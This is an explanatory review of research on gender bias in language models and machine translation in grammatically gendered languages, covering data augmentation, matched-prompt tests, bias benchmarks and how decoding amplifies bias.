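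Derner and colleagues suggest using female-biased text to correct a model's bias. But the ratios near 1 probably depend on the amount of training. The stories about women contained almost no men, so longer training on them would likely push the output past parity. Training on the balanced stories left about two masculine references for each feminine one in most of the Spanish and Valencian results. Longer training also has a drawback, because the generated stories became more alike when the team substantially increased the number of steps.

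The samples were small, with five runs of ten stories, each about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For one Valencian model, the ratio before training was 3.77 with a standard deviation of 1.28. Every run used the same ten openings, so the runs don't show how much the result depends on the choice of openings. One of the Spanish openings itself contains a masculine plural, *altos directivos* (senior managers).

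A more basic limit is that the training changed who the stories were about but not the grammar, since the Spanish stories about women followed the same agreement rules as those about men. The English ratios moved in the same direction even though English nouns have no gender classes, so grammatical gender is not necessary for the effect. The experiment also did not measure stereotyping, because it only counted references.

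A test of the masculine generic would keep the characters in the training text the same and change only the wording, for example from *los profesores* to *los profesores y las profesoras*. The nearest equivalent in English gave a mixed result. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tests versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, that Bartl and Leavy had trained further on English text in which neutral terms replaced gendered ones and singular "they" replaced "he" and "she". After this training, the models gave singular "they" a higher probability, but they still gave masculine words the highest probability when referring back to neutral plural nouns. A small amount of neutral text evidently does not erase a default that a model has already learned. According to *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a version of Llama 2 still strongly associated jobs with gender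 even after further training in Basque, which has no grammatical gender.

Chatbots also go through post-training, which trains them to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) asked OLMo 3 for stories about people whose job and education they specified. When the prompt didn't specify the person's gender, each stage of post-training increased the odds that the model would make the person female. A base model may therefore write mostly about men while the chatbot built on it does not.

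### Changing a noun and repairing the sentence

The reversed copies in the small English models are an example of counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for English. For each training sentence, a program adds a copy that replaces every gendered word with its partner. Given "The doctor ran because he is late", it adds "The doctor ran because she is late".

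Suppose a corpus has 90 sentences about male engineers and 10 about female ones. Augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, so the corpus then has 100 of each. Men and women are now equally frequent, and the pointwise mutual information between "engineer" and either gender is 0, so the method addresses both representation bias and stereotyping bias. Each copy keeps the other words in the sentence, so those words also become balanced between the genders. In one English coreference system, augmentation reduced Lu and colleagues' bias score from 3.00 to 1.03 without reducing accuracy.

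Simple swapping fails in Spanish because of agreement. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give the example *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"). Replacing only the noun produces *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, in which a feminine noun has a masculine article and two masculine adjectives. Their program repairs the sentence in four steps:

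1. It finds each word's lemma, part of speech, gender and number, and works out which words depend on which.
2. It changes the gender of the chosen noun.
3. It infers which other words must change gender.
4. It produces the new form of each of those words from its lemma.

| Original word | Gender before | Gender after | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El* | masculine | feminine | *La* |
| *ingeniero* | masculine | feminine, set in step 2 | *ingeniera* |
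| *alemán* | masculine | feminine | *alemana* |
| *es* | none | none | *es* |
| *muy* | none | none | *muy* |
| *experto* | masculine | feminine | *experta* |

The third step is the hardest. The program gives each possible set of grammatical tags (such as "masculine singular") a score, which is a product of two kinds of factors:

score = product of φ(tag) over all words × product of ψ(tag 1, tag 2) over all linked pairs of words

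The factor ψ, which the program learns from sentences annotated by linguists, is high when two linked words agree as they should. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes by taking the value α, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 if the tag changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set the logarithm of α to 1, so α is about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

If ψ is 20 when a noun and adjective agree and 1 when they do not, keeping *alemán* masculine after the noun has become *ingeniera* scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7. Making it feminine scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the program uses the feminine form. *Es* has no gender to change, so it stays the same.

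To test the program, the team rewrote 136 Spanish sentences by hand. The program found 74% of the words that needed a new gender, and 93% of its changes were correct. A simple rule that covered only articles and adjectives made correct changes more often (97%) but found only 51% of the words. The program made errors with nouns joined by a conjunction. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change *ingeniero* but leave *escritor* masculine, because joined nouns can have different genders and the program does not identify these two as referring to the same person.

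Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia sentences in Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew. For each language, they used the original text, the original plus copies with only the noun swapped, and the original plus copies with the noun swapped and agreement repaired. The table shows the log probabilities that the Spanish models assigned to three openings of a sentence about a good engineer. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability.

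| Phrase | Original text | Noun swapped | Noun swapped and agreement repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

If these are natural logarithms, the model trained on the original text assigned the masculine phrase about 40 times the probability of the feminine one. Training with repaired copies reduced this ratio to about seven. Simple swapping did not reduce the ratio for this phrase, and it made the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* about twice as likely as the correct masculine phrase. Zmigrod and colleagues report the masculine-feminine gap after simple swapping as 6.2, but the gap calculated from their own figures is 3.8.

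Across all the test phrases, repaired copies reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The gap alone does not separate stereotypes from the masculine default, because *el ingeniero* can refer to an engineer of any gender. A separate analysis of Spanish nouns that occurred mostly in one gender is more informative. Bias fell for both the mostly masculine and the mostly feminine nouns, which a general shift towards feminine forms would not explain.

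Masculine generics create a further difficulty for this method, because the copy of a sentence can be grammatical but differ slightly in meaning. A sentence about what *los ingenieros* need to know can apply to all engineers, while its copy about *las ingenieras* applies only to women.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) applies the same approach to Spanish, French and Italian. In French and Italian, the program rarely marked articles for change, so the researchers added a rule that always marked the article belonging to the chosen noun. They also had to restore contractions, such as Spanish *del* for *de el* ("of the"). In *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023), the researchers avoided repairing agreement by swapping words in English and then translating the sentences into six Indian languages.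 This should produce more grammatical sentences than swapping words directly in those languages, but any gender bias in the translation system can enter the new training text.

Augmentation can show that breaking the link between gender and the rest of a sentence reduces bias, and therefore that the link causes bias. It doesn't separate bias that came through the gender endings from bias that came through the content words, because each copy pairs the opposite endings with the same content.

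### Dutch job nouns with and without a feminine ending

Many Dutch job nouns have both a general form, such as *directeur* (a director of any gender), and a feminine one, such as *directrice* (a female director), so researchers can use Dutch to compare unmarked and marked nouns. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant*, trained a version of BERT, an early model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 508 Dutch books. They did not alter the text, so the study is not strictly an experiment on training data. But they trained the model from scratch, so its associations could only have come from the 26 million words in those books.

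The test used sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). The team checked whether the contextual vector of the job noun fell on the male or female side of a gender direction. The side matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones. The breakdown below shows the share of job nouns on the female side, calculated from the published accuracies.

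| Job | General form, male subject | General form, female subject | Feminine form, female subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 7% | 9% | 83% |
| Mostly done by women | 60% | 60% | 97% |

The subject of the sentence made almost no difference. A plumber's vector was on the male side whether the sentence began with "the man" or "the woman". The type of job and a feminine ending on the noun both mattered a great deal, so the vectors reflected learned associations with jobs as well as explicit marking on the noun.

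"Ignores" may still be too strong a word for what the model does with female subjects. The test records only which side a vector is on, so it misses shifts that do not cross the middle. The model might also store the person's gender in the vector for *vrouw* rather than in the one for *loodgieter*. The team did not test what the model would write next. Klein and colleagues claim only a correlation between feminine endings and the female side, because the books mix endings and stereotypes together. They propose a cleaner test with invented job titles such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which have gendered endings but no stereotypes.

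### Learning the gender of invented nouns

In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) used invented nouns to study grammatical gender in French. They trained two small models on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. One was an LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and the other was a transformer, the design used in most current language models. They created each noun by averaging the vectors of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine).

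The models then trained on one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender through its article, as in *j'ai vu la…* ("I saw the…"). This training changed only the word vectors. In the test, the models had to choose between the masculine and feminine forms of a different kind of word, such as the adjective *vert* or *verte* (green).

After one example, the LSTM chose the right adjective for 96.5% of masculine nouns and 82.4% of feminine ones. With participles, such as *fixé* or *fixée* (fixed), the figures were 97.5% and 90.6%. The transformer learned more slowly but showed a similar gap, with 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones after five examples. Both models therefore defaulted to the masculine, but one feminine article usually overrode this default.

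Stereotypes about men and women probably don't explain why the models preferred masculine gender for a noun meaning something halfway between a ring and a bracelet. The preference also appeared with existing nouns. Both models were about 4 percentage points less accurate for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, although the two groups were similarly frequent in the training text. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that French may have more masculine nouns, or that writers sometimes leave out feminine endings.

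The default did not appear in every kind of agreement. In another version, the models learned a noun's gender from an adjective or participle and then chose between *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"). After one adjective, the LSTM was right for 94.9% of masculine and 94.3% of feminine nouns. After one participle, it did slightly better with feminine nouns (95.6%) than with masculine ones (92.5%). Both the training sentences and the test differed from the first version, so it is unclear which change removed the gap.

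In a similar experiment, 25 native French speakers also leaned towards the masculine. Unlike the models, they were most biased with *lequel* and *laquelle*, where their accuracy for feminine nouns was close to chance. The learning sentence stayed on the screen throughout, so they did not need to remember it. They may have relied on how the invented words sounded, a cue the models did not have because they treated each word as a single unit.

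## Matched prompts that differ only in gender or language

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial chatbot and can rarely see its training text, but they can test it with matched prompts, which differ only in one gender cue or in the language. Because a chatbot's answers vary partly at random, a single pair proves little. Researchers therefore send each prompt many times and compare the two sets of answers, for example by the share that recommends an engineering degree.

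### How a single ending reveals a user's gender

An English speaker can write "I'm tired of my job. What could I study?" without revealing their gender. In Spanish, the most natural version of the first sentence reveals it:

| Spanish wording | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|
| *Estoy cansado de mi trabajo* | a man |
| *Estoy cansada de mi trabajo* | a woman |
| *Me cansa mi trabajo* ("my job tires me") | nothing |

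The first two sentences differ by one letter. A Spanish speaker can avoid the cue, as in the third, but few people have a reason to think about it, and a long message will probably contain at least one such ending.

*Beyond Names* (Benedetto et al., 2026) found that grammatical gender markers alone shifted the advice that language models gave about education, without a name or any statement of the user's gender. Up to 76% of the bias seen with names was present with markers alone.

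For example, suppose a model recommends engineering to 50% of users with men's names and 25% of users with women's names, a gap of 25 percentage points. If changing only the endings produces a gap of 19 points, the markers reproduce 76% of the effect of the names. The figure is a maximum, so the markers reproduced less of the bias in other comparisons. Names may also account for more than the remaining 24%, because a name and an ending both convey the user's gender, and adding one to the other may have little further effect.

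Names had already changed such advice in earlier models. Due, Das and Andersen (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT what children aged 10 to 16 could become, using typical girls' and boys' names in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi. The share of suggestions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics differed greatly between the two sets of names. However, a name can also suggest a person's age, religion or social class. An adjective ending conveys much less about these, so it isolates gender better.

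Prompts that state the user's gender directly make an even cleaner test. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Llama and Gemma models recommended engineering to men and social policy to women and transgender users. Women and transgender users still received many social-policy suggestions when the prompt emphasised a strong engineering background. This is hard to defend as a reasonable guess about an unknown person, because the prompt already contained better evidence of what the person could study.

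A model can infer from the ending of *cansada* that the user is a woman, but nothing in the ending connects women with social policy. The model must have learned that connection elsewhere, and English-language models learn it too. Grammatical gender therefore gives a model more opportunities to apply a stereotype, even if it doesn't create the stereotype.

A neutral version such as *Me cansa mi trabajo* (my job tires me) would add a baseline. If its answers matched those for the masculine *cansado*, the model would be treating an unknown user as a man and changing its advice for women. If they fell halfway between those for *cansado* and *cansada*, both endings would be affecting the advice. Prompts about a third person need more care, because a masculine noun such as *un estudiante* (a student) may refer to someone of any gender.

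### Sixteen stereotypes in thirty languages

*EuroGEST* (2025) is broader than the advice tests, covering 16 gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. It extends an earlier set of test sentences, mostly by automatic translation.

The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence. An invented Spanish example is the pair *Estoy acostumbrado a dirigir equipos* and *Estoy acostumbrada a dirigir equipos* ("I am used to leading teams"). Only the ending of *acostumbrado* or *acostumbrada* shows the speaker's gender, and the stereotype is that men are leaders. English has no such ending, so the gendered words have to be added around the sentence, as in "he said" or "she said".

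If P(m) and P(f) are the probabilities of the two versions, the preference for the masculine one is:

masculine share = P(m) / (P(m) + P(f))

A share above 0.5 is weak evidence of a stereotype, because a model may favor masculine endings in every sentence. Suppose the share is 0.8 for the sentence about leading teams and 0.6 for one about feeling attractive. The model favors the masculine in both, but the difference of 0.2 suggests that it associates leadership with men more than it does attractiveness. Comparing sentences about male and female stereotypes in this way largely removes the effect of a general bias toward masculine endings.

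The strongest stereotypes were the same across models and languages: that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and instruction tuning did not consistently reduce them.

The similarity across languages is some evidence against grammar as the main source of the stereotypes. If gendered endings created them, the pattern should look different in languages without such endings. But the models are multilingual and may carry associations from English text into their other languages. The test sentences also come from one original set, so the test cannot detect a stereotype specific to, say, Portugal or Poland.

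Xiao and Li criticise the benchmark because its labels equate grammatical gender with the gender of people. This objection is weak for sentences such as the pair about leading teams, where the adjective agrees with the speaker. A woman who says *acostumbrada* uses the feminine because she is a woman. The objection is stronger for epicene nouns, as in *Soy una persona ordenada* ("I am a tidy person"). A man would use the same form, and a label based on the ending would wrongly mark him as female.

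Xiao and Li don't report how many labels have this problem. They raise the same objection to the Spanish counts of Derner and colleagues, although those counts leave out words for things. Checking for epicene nouns would probably answer most of the objection in both cases.

### The adjectives that Spanish models use

*From Body to Mind* (Garrido-Munoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Raez, 2026) gave 20 Spanish text-generating models, with 760 million to 11 billion parameters, sentence openings about men and women in neutral contexts and collected the adjectives that followed. Because the models generated the adjectives, the test could find stereotypes that its designers had not thought of, which a test with fixed sentences cannot do.

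The researchers then sorted the adjectives by hand into broad classes of meaning, focusing on body, behaviour, feeling and mind. The models disproportionately described women by their bodies and emotions, and more often associated men with behaviour and thought. Earlier Spanish models that fill in hidden words had shown similar patterns.

Grammatical agreement alone can't explain this result, because it changes an adjective's ending but not the class it belongs to. *Guapo* and *guapa* (good-looking), for example, both describe the body. The models must also have learned to describe women and men in different terms. This doesn't conflict with the findings about keys and bridges, because the descriptions here are of people.

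The study covers only Spanish, so it cannot show whether gendered grammar strengthens the pattern. An English version would need the same openings, the same classes of meaning and models trained on comparable text.

### Whether more gender marking means more bias

Grammatical gender could plausibly increase or reduce gender bias. A language that marks gender in most sentences about people gives a model more training data for tracking it, and users of that language reveal their own gender more often. But a marked word can also settle a question that an English model would have to answer with a stereotype, as *enfermera* did in the Spanish coreference example.

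*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* makes the most direct comparison. Its prompts ask which jobs would suit a friend who has just lost theirs and may have to return to their country of origin. It varies the friend's pronoun, country of origin and current country, and uses prompts in English, Spanish and German. The English prompts use "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe", and the others also include non-binary pronouns, such as *elle* in Spanish and *xier* in German.

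The researchers sent 300,000 prompts to five models of the Llama family, but only Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, answered in all three languages. Another model sorted the recommended jobs into 22 categories, and people agreed with its choices for 87.6% of a sample of 250 job titles. *Limpiador* and *limpiadora* (male and female cleaner) fall into the same category, so a difference in the ending of a job title doesn't count as bias.

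One of the two measures of bias was the L2 norm, the distance between the observed shares and equal shares:

L2 = √[ Σ (observed share − equal share)² ]

With four sets of pronouns, an equal share is 25%. If 55% of the recommendations in one job category go to "she" and 15% to each of the others, the distance is √(0.30² + 3 × 0.10²), or about 0.35. Equal shares would give zero. The other measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, also compares the observed shares with equal ones. The two measures had a rank correlation above 0.99, so they provide almost the same information.

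Both Llama 3 models gave more balanced results in Spanish than in English or German. The researchers found this surprising because Spanish marks gender more often than English. They suggest that models may give less weight to pronouns in Spanish because Spanish speakers usually leave them out.

The wording of the prompts could also be responsible. One printed Spanish example introduces the friend as *una persona conocida* (an acquaintance) who *ha sido despedida* (has lost their job). *Persona* is always grammatically feminine, so *conocida* and *despedida* are feminine whatever the friend's gender. If the version with *él* (he) keeps this wording, it combines feminine endings with a masculine pronoun. The gender cue would then be weaker than in English, and similar answers for men and women would reveal little about Spanish in general.

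Sample size is another problem for Llama 3. It recommended 7,837 jobs in English, 18,858 in German and 44,910 in Spanish. Divided among 22 categories, four sets of pronouns and 25 countries, that averages about 4, 9 and 20 jobs per combination. Small samples tend to look uneven even when the underlying probabilities are equal. For example, four tosses of a fair coin come out three to one more often than two to two. Llama 3 Instruct gave at least 129,000 recommendations in each language, so sample size is a much less likely explanation for its Spanish result.

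Equal shares across job categories are also a debatable standard because, as the researchers acknowledge, a society may not need as many architects and engineers as teachers. For gender bias, the mix of pronouns within a category matters more than the category's size. In English, Latxa, the version of Llama 2 further trained in Basque, spread its recommendations fairly evenly across job categories but hardly ever used "she" in some of them. Llama 3 Instruct favoured some categories over others but had the same mix of pronouns in each.

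The instruction-tuned models were the least biased in this test, while *EuroGEST* found no consistent benefit from instruction tuning. These results are compatible because a chatbot can learn to give similar job advice to everyone and still assign a higher probability to the masculine form of a sentence about leadership.

### When agreement makes a model look unbiased

Biesialska, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, compared BERT and RoBERTa, relatively small models that fill in hidden words, in English, German, Spanish and Polish. Polish models had the lowest stereotyping score, followed by Spanish ones, while German and English models had similar average scores. Polish also marks gender in some verb forms, so at first sight the result suggests that more gender marking means less bias.

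The test measured how strongly the models linked men and women with parts of the economy. Biesialska and colleagues avoided job titles because their endings had distorted the scores. With Spanish job titles, the scores for jobs held mostly by men, mostly by women or equally by both had overlapped. They used sentences such as "She works in the construction sector" instead and calculated a score in three steps:

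1. They hid "she" and recorded the probability that the model would fill the gap with it.
2. They also hid "construction" and recorded the probability of "she" again.
3. They divided the first probability by the second and took the logarithm.

association = log [ p("she", sector visible) / p("she", sector hidden) ]

If "construction" lowers the probability of "she" from 0.4 to 0.2, the association is log(0.5), or −0.69 with natural logarithms. The team averaged the scores for female and male words separately, then subtracted the male average from the female average.

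In Polish, this method can fail because of gender agreement. One of the templates means "[person] applied for a job in the [sector] sector". The verb is *ubiegała się* for a woman and *ubiegał się* for a man, so if it stays visible when the person is hidden, the model can use it to identify the person's gender. Suppose the probability of *ona* (she) is 0.90 with "construction" visible and 0.92 with it hidden. The measured association is then only −0.02, even if the model strongly links construction with men.

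Three of the five printed Polish templates contain a word of this kind, compared with one of the German templates and none of the Spanish or English ones. Biesialska and colleagues suggest that Polish agreement may affect how models learn about gender. The visible verb endings are a simpler explanation, and they would make the models look less biased without changing what the models have learned. Testing with only the other two Polish templates could distinguish between the explanations.

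The overall score can also hide bias, because it averages the differences for agriculture, industry and services, and differences in opposite directions cancel out. A model that leans towards men by 0.3 in agriculture and in industry, and towards women by 0.6 in services, gets an average of zero despite having a clear stereotype about each sector. The team also plotted each sector separately, which avoids this.

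Biesialska and colleagues use the term "representation bias" for something other than how often a text mentions men and women. They mean the difference between a model's lean and the actual workforce:

their representation bias = average lean of the model − average lean of the workforce

The lean of the workforce is the difference between women's and men's shares, averaged over the three sectors. It is the same for every model in a language, so under the formula, all of that language's models fall on a straight line. The "clear trade-off" the paper reports between the two biases therefore follows from the definitions and is not a finding about language models.

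The same formula favours Polish. These averages are calculated from the paper's workforce figures:

| Language | Average lean of the workforce | Score of a model with no lean at all |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| German | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Polish | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | −0.24 | 0.24 |

A Polish model can thus get a low score by leaning towards neither gender, while a Spanish model that behaves the same way gets a much higher one. The difference comes from the countries' labour statistics, mainly women's share of Poland's agricultural workforce, which is almost half.

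The ranking of the other languages is not stable either, because it depends on which model sizes are in the sample. With all sizes included, models for the gendered languages clustered more closely around zero than the English ones did. Without the large models, which tended to be more biased, the English models were on average closer to zero than the German and Spanish ones.

Newer comparisons don't show a simple relationship either. In *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open-weight models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. They measured how the models associated gender with five groups of traits: agency (such as being assertive), communality (such as being caring), dominance, weakness and giftedness. The models could also choose non-binary people as an answer. Traditional stereotypes persisted to varying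 degrees, and associations with non-binary people varied considerably between languages.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, did not remove these associations, so they are unlikely to be accidents of sampling. But English is the only one of the six languages without grammatical gender, and comparing one such language with five others cannot isolate the effect of grammar.

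*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found significant gender bias in ChatGPT in every language it examined. Models can also differ greatly within one language. In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, Derner and Batistič found that some models mentioned men and women almost equally often, while others were far from balanced. Czech grammar is the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models' data, design or training.

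### Culture, data and translation

Switching a prompt from *cansado* to *cansada* changes one letter, whereas switching from Spanish to English also changes the wording of the test, the society that the training text describes, and how much of that text the model was trained on. Any of these could produce a difference that looks like an effect of grammar.

Culture is the most obvious problem. Spanish and English texts reflect working life in different countries, so a model could learn different stereotypes from them even if the two languages had identical grammar. Biesialska and colleagues compared Spanish models with the workforce of Spain alone, although people in many countries write Spanish. Even among Spanish speakers, the object ratings collected by Zunino and colleagues differed between Argentina, Chile and Spain.

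A model trained on little text in a language may seem fair because it handles the language too poorly for a change of pronoun to affect its answers much. Nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English, so a low bias score in another language could mean that the model had learned less of everything in that language, including stereotypes. The finding that larger models have stronger stereotypes is consistent with this, since larger models are usually better at handling languages with little training data. One check is to measure how well a model handles each language and compare bias only between languages it handles about equally well.

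Translation can change a test even when every sentence is correct. A translator may have to choose a gender that the English leaves open, or may avoid the choice with *persona*, as in the prompt about the friend. The stereotype itself may not transfer either. *EsBBQ and CABBQ* (2025) adapted an English bias test to Spanish, Catalan and the culture of Spain by hand because of concerns about the shortcomings of machine translation. The paper also added new templates and involved members of the relevant communities. These changes should make the test more realistic in Spain, but they also make the results harder to compare with the English ones because the questions differ.

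### Gendered languages and inequality between countries

The same difficulties affect a well-known argument about people. *The Gendering of Language* (Prewitt-Freilino, Caswell and Laakso, 2011) compared gender equality in 111 countries by the type of language spoken. Countries with gendered languages were less equal than the others, and those with natural-gender languages such as English were the most equal. Biesialska and colleagues cite this finding as background for their comparison of models.

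Countries with genderless languages ranked second on gender equality, behind countries with natural-gender languages, but they should have ranked first if gender marking itself caused inequality. Prewitt-Freilino and colleagues suggest that speakers of natural-gender languages can revise sexist wording more easily, for example to "he or she". Prewitt-Freilino also told Live Science that gender-neutral pronouns probably make people think of men. These explanations may be right, but they were added to account for the unexpected ranking.

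The average pattern also doesn't hold across the four countries in the comparison of BERT and RoBERTa models. On the World Economic Forum's 2022 index, where 1 means full equality, Germany scored 0.801 and Spain 0.788, slightly higher than the English-speaking country at 0.780, while Poland scored 0.709. Four countries are too few to refute a correlation across 111, but they show that a country's grammar predicts little about its gender equality.

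Countries are not independent tests of a language's effect. Spain and its former colonies share a language because of their history, which also shaped their religion and laws, so counting each country separately can make one historical connection look like many separate pieces of evidence. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that researchers have questioned whether language itself has anything to do with women's lower wages and lesser political success in these countries.

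In *Gendered Language*, Jakiela and Ozier (2022) classified more than 4,000 languages by grammatical gender, covering over 99% of the world's population. Women had less education and were less likely to work or look for work where gendered languages were more common, both across and within countries. The comparisons within countries are more convincing because people in the same country share a national government. But language groups in one country can still differ in religion, region and wealth, so the correlation doesn't show that grammar is the cause.

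Researchers can avoid much of this problem when they test language models, because they can change a prompt in ways they cannot change a society. They come closest to a controlled comparison by giving the same model three Spanish prompts, *Estoy cansada de mi trabajo*, *Estoy cansado de mi trabajo* and *Me cansa mi trabajo*. The culture and the training data are the same for all three, and no translation is needed.

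## Translation into gendered languages

A program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish usually has to write either *el doctor* or *la doctora*, even if the English doesn't specify the doctor's gender, and French requires a similar choice. Over many sentences, these choices show which gender the program uses by default and which jobs it associates with women.

A program translating into a gendered language sometimes has to guess a person's gender, but sometimes the source sentence specifies it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives an example of both: "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so the Spanish translation *el doctor* is an error. Nothing indicates the nurse's gender, so *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are both acceptable. If a program always writes *la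 enfermera* in such sentences, no single translation is identifiably wrong, and the bias is visible only across many translations.

### How a preference becomes a rule

If a model gives *el doctor* a probability of 80% and *la doctora* 20% in an ambiguous sentence, a program that always picks the more likely form will write *el doctor* every time. Turning an 80% preference into 100% of the output is called amplification. A program that samples, choosing each form in proportion to its probability, will write *la doctora* about one time in five.

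If 80 of every 100 doctors in the source sentences really are men, the two methods compare as follows:

| Per 100 sentences | Always the likelier form | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine forms written | 0 | 20 |
| Men translated correctly | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Women translated correctly | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total correct | 80 | 68 |

Always choosing the likelier form gives more correct translations than sampling, but all 20 of its errors are women translated as men. Sampling makes 32 errors, half about men and half about women. A developer who looks only at total accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the method that amplifies bias.

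Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results between sampling from the model's original probabilities and always choosing the most likely form. At temperature T, odds of 4 to 1 for the masculine become 4^(1/T) to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, 0.5 raises them to 16 to 1 (94% masculine), and 0 always gives the masculine.

Translation programs have traditionally used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared beam search with sampling for German-to-English translation. Sampling produced 35% of the instances of "she" it should have, and beam search produced only 4%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team gave the beam-search model far less training so that both systems had the same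 overall quality.

Their fully trained models provide better evidence. Beam search shifted the output towards male pronouns in English, but towards *sie* in German, which is the more common pronoun because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Beam search therefore amplifies whichever form is more frequent, masculine or not. Developers still use beam search because it improves translations. It raised the fully trained model's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 14 points.

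Sampling also doesn't help when the model assigns almost no probability to a form. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 translations of each test sentence from dedicated translation models. One sentence was "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". All the Spanish and French translations from the model OPUS-MT made the mechanic masculine. When "she" replaced "they", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations made the mechanic feminine. The masculine form was still more likely, so amplification can also cause errors when a pronoun makes the gender clear.

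Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the choice of gender in Spanish and French translations varied less when the source used "they" than when it used "he" or "she". An unbiased model should vary its choice more when the source is ambiguous. Removing the gender component from the vectors of job words, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for English, raised the number of translations with a feminine mechanic in the "she" sentence only from 43 to 55. In Ukrainian, the same method overcorrected and made the mechanic feminine even with "they".

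### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, the first large test of gender bias in translation, from two sets of English sentences about people with different jobs. It has 3,888 sentences, and the correct gender is male in 1,826, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Stereotypical pairings, such as a female nurse, are as common as anti-stereotypical ones, such as a female doctor. The stereotypes are based on US labour statistics.

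The scoring is automatic and has three steps:

1. The program under test translates every sentence.
2. A second program finds the translation of the job noun.
3. A third program determines its gender from the grammar of the translation.

Native speakers agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time and with each other 90%. The table gives the 2019 results for Spanish and French, with gaps in F-score points.

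| System | Language | Accuracy | Masculine minus feminine | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate | French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | Spanish | 47.3% | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | French | 44.7% | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Amazon Translate | Spanish | 59.4% | 15.4 | 22.3 |
| Amazon Translate | French | 55.2% | 17.7 | 24.9 |
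| SYSTRAN | Spanish | 45.6% | 46.3 | 15.0 |
| SYSTRAN | French | 45.0% | 44.0 | 9.4 |

A program that made every job noun masculine would score 47%, and half of these results are near or below that level. The two gaps also measure different things. Google's French output had only a small masculine lead but one of the largest stereotype gaps, while SYSTRAN's had a large masculine lead but a small stereotype gap. A strong masculine default can hide stereotypes, because a program that writes nearly everything in the masculine will treat nurses and doctors much the same.

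Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before the nouns for women and "handsome" before those for men, and Google's accuracy in translating gender into Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes "the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". Google translated the pronoun as *ella* but the baker as the masculine *el panadero*. When the sentence mentioned "the pretty baker", the translation became *la panadera bonita*. The stereotyped adjective thus made the noun feminine when the explicit pronoun had not. This may be partly because the adjective was right next to the noun, whereas the program had to work out whom "she" referred to.

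### What has changed since 2019

*A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers published up to 2024. Half of the 2024 papers studied large language models. The papers consistently found that these models still repeat gender stereotypes and default to masculine forms.

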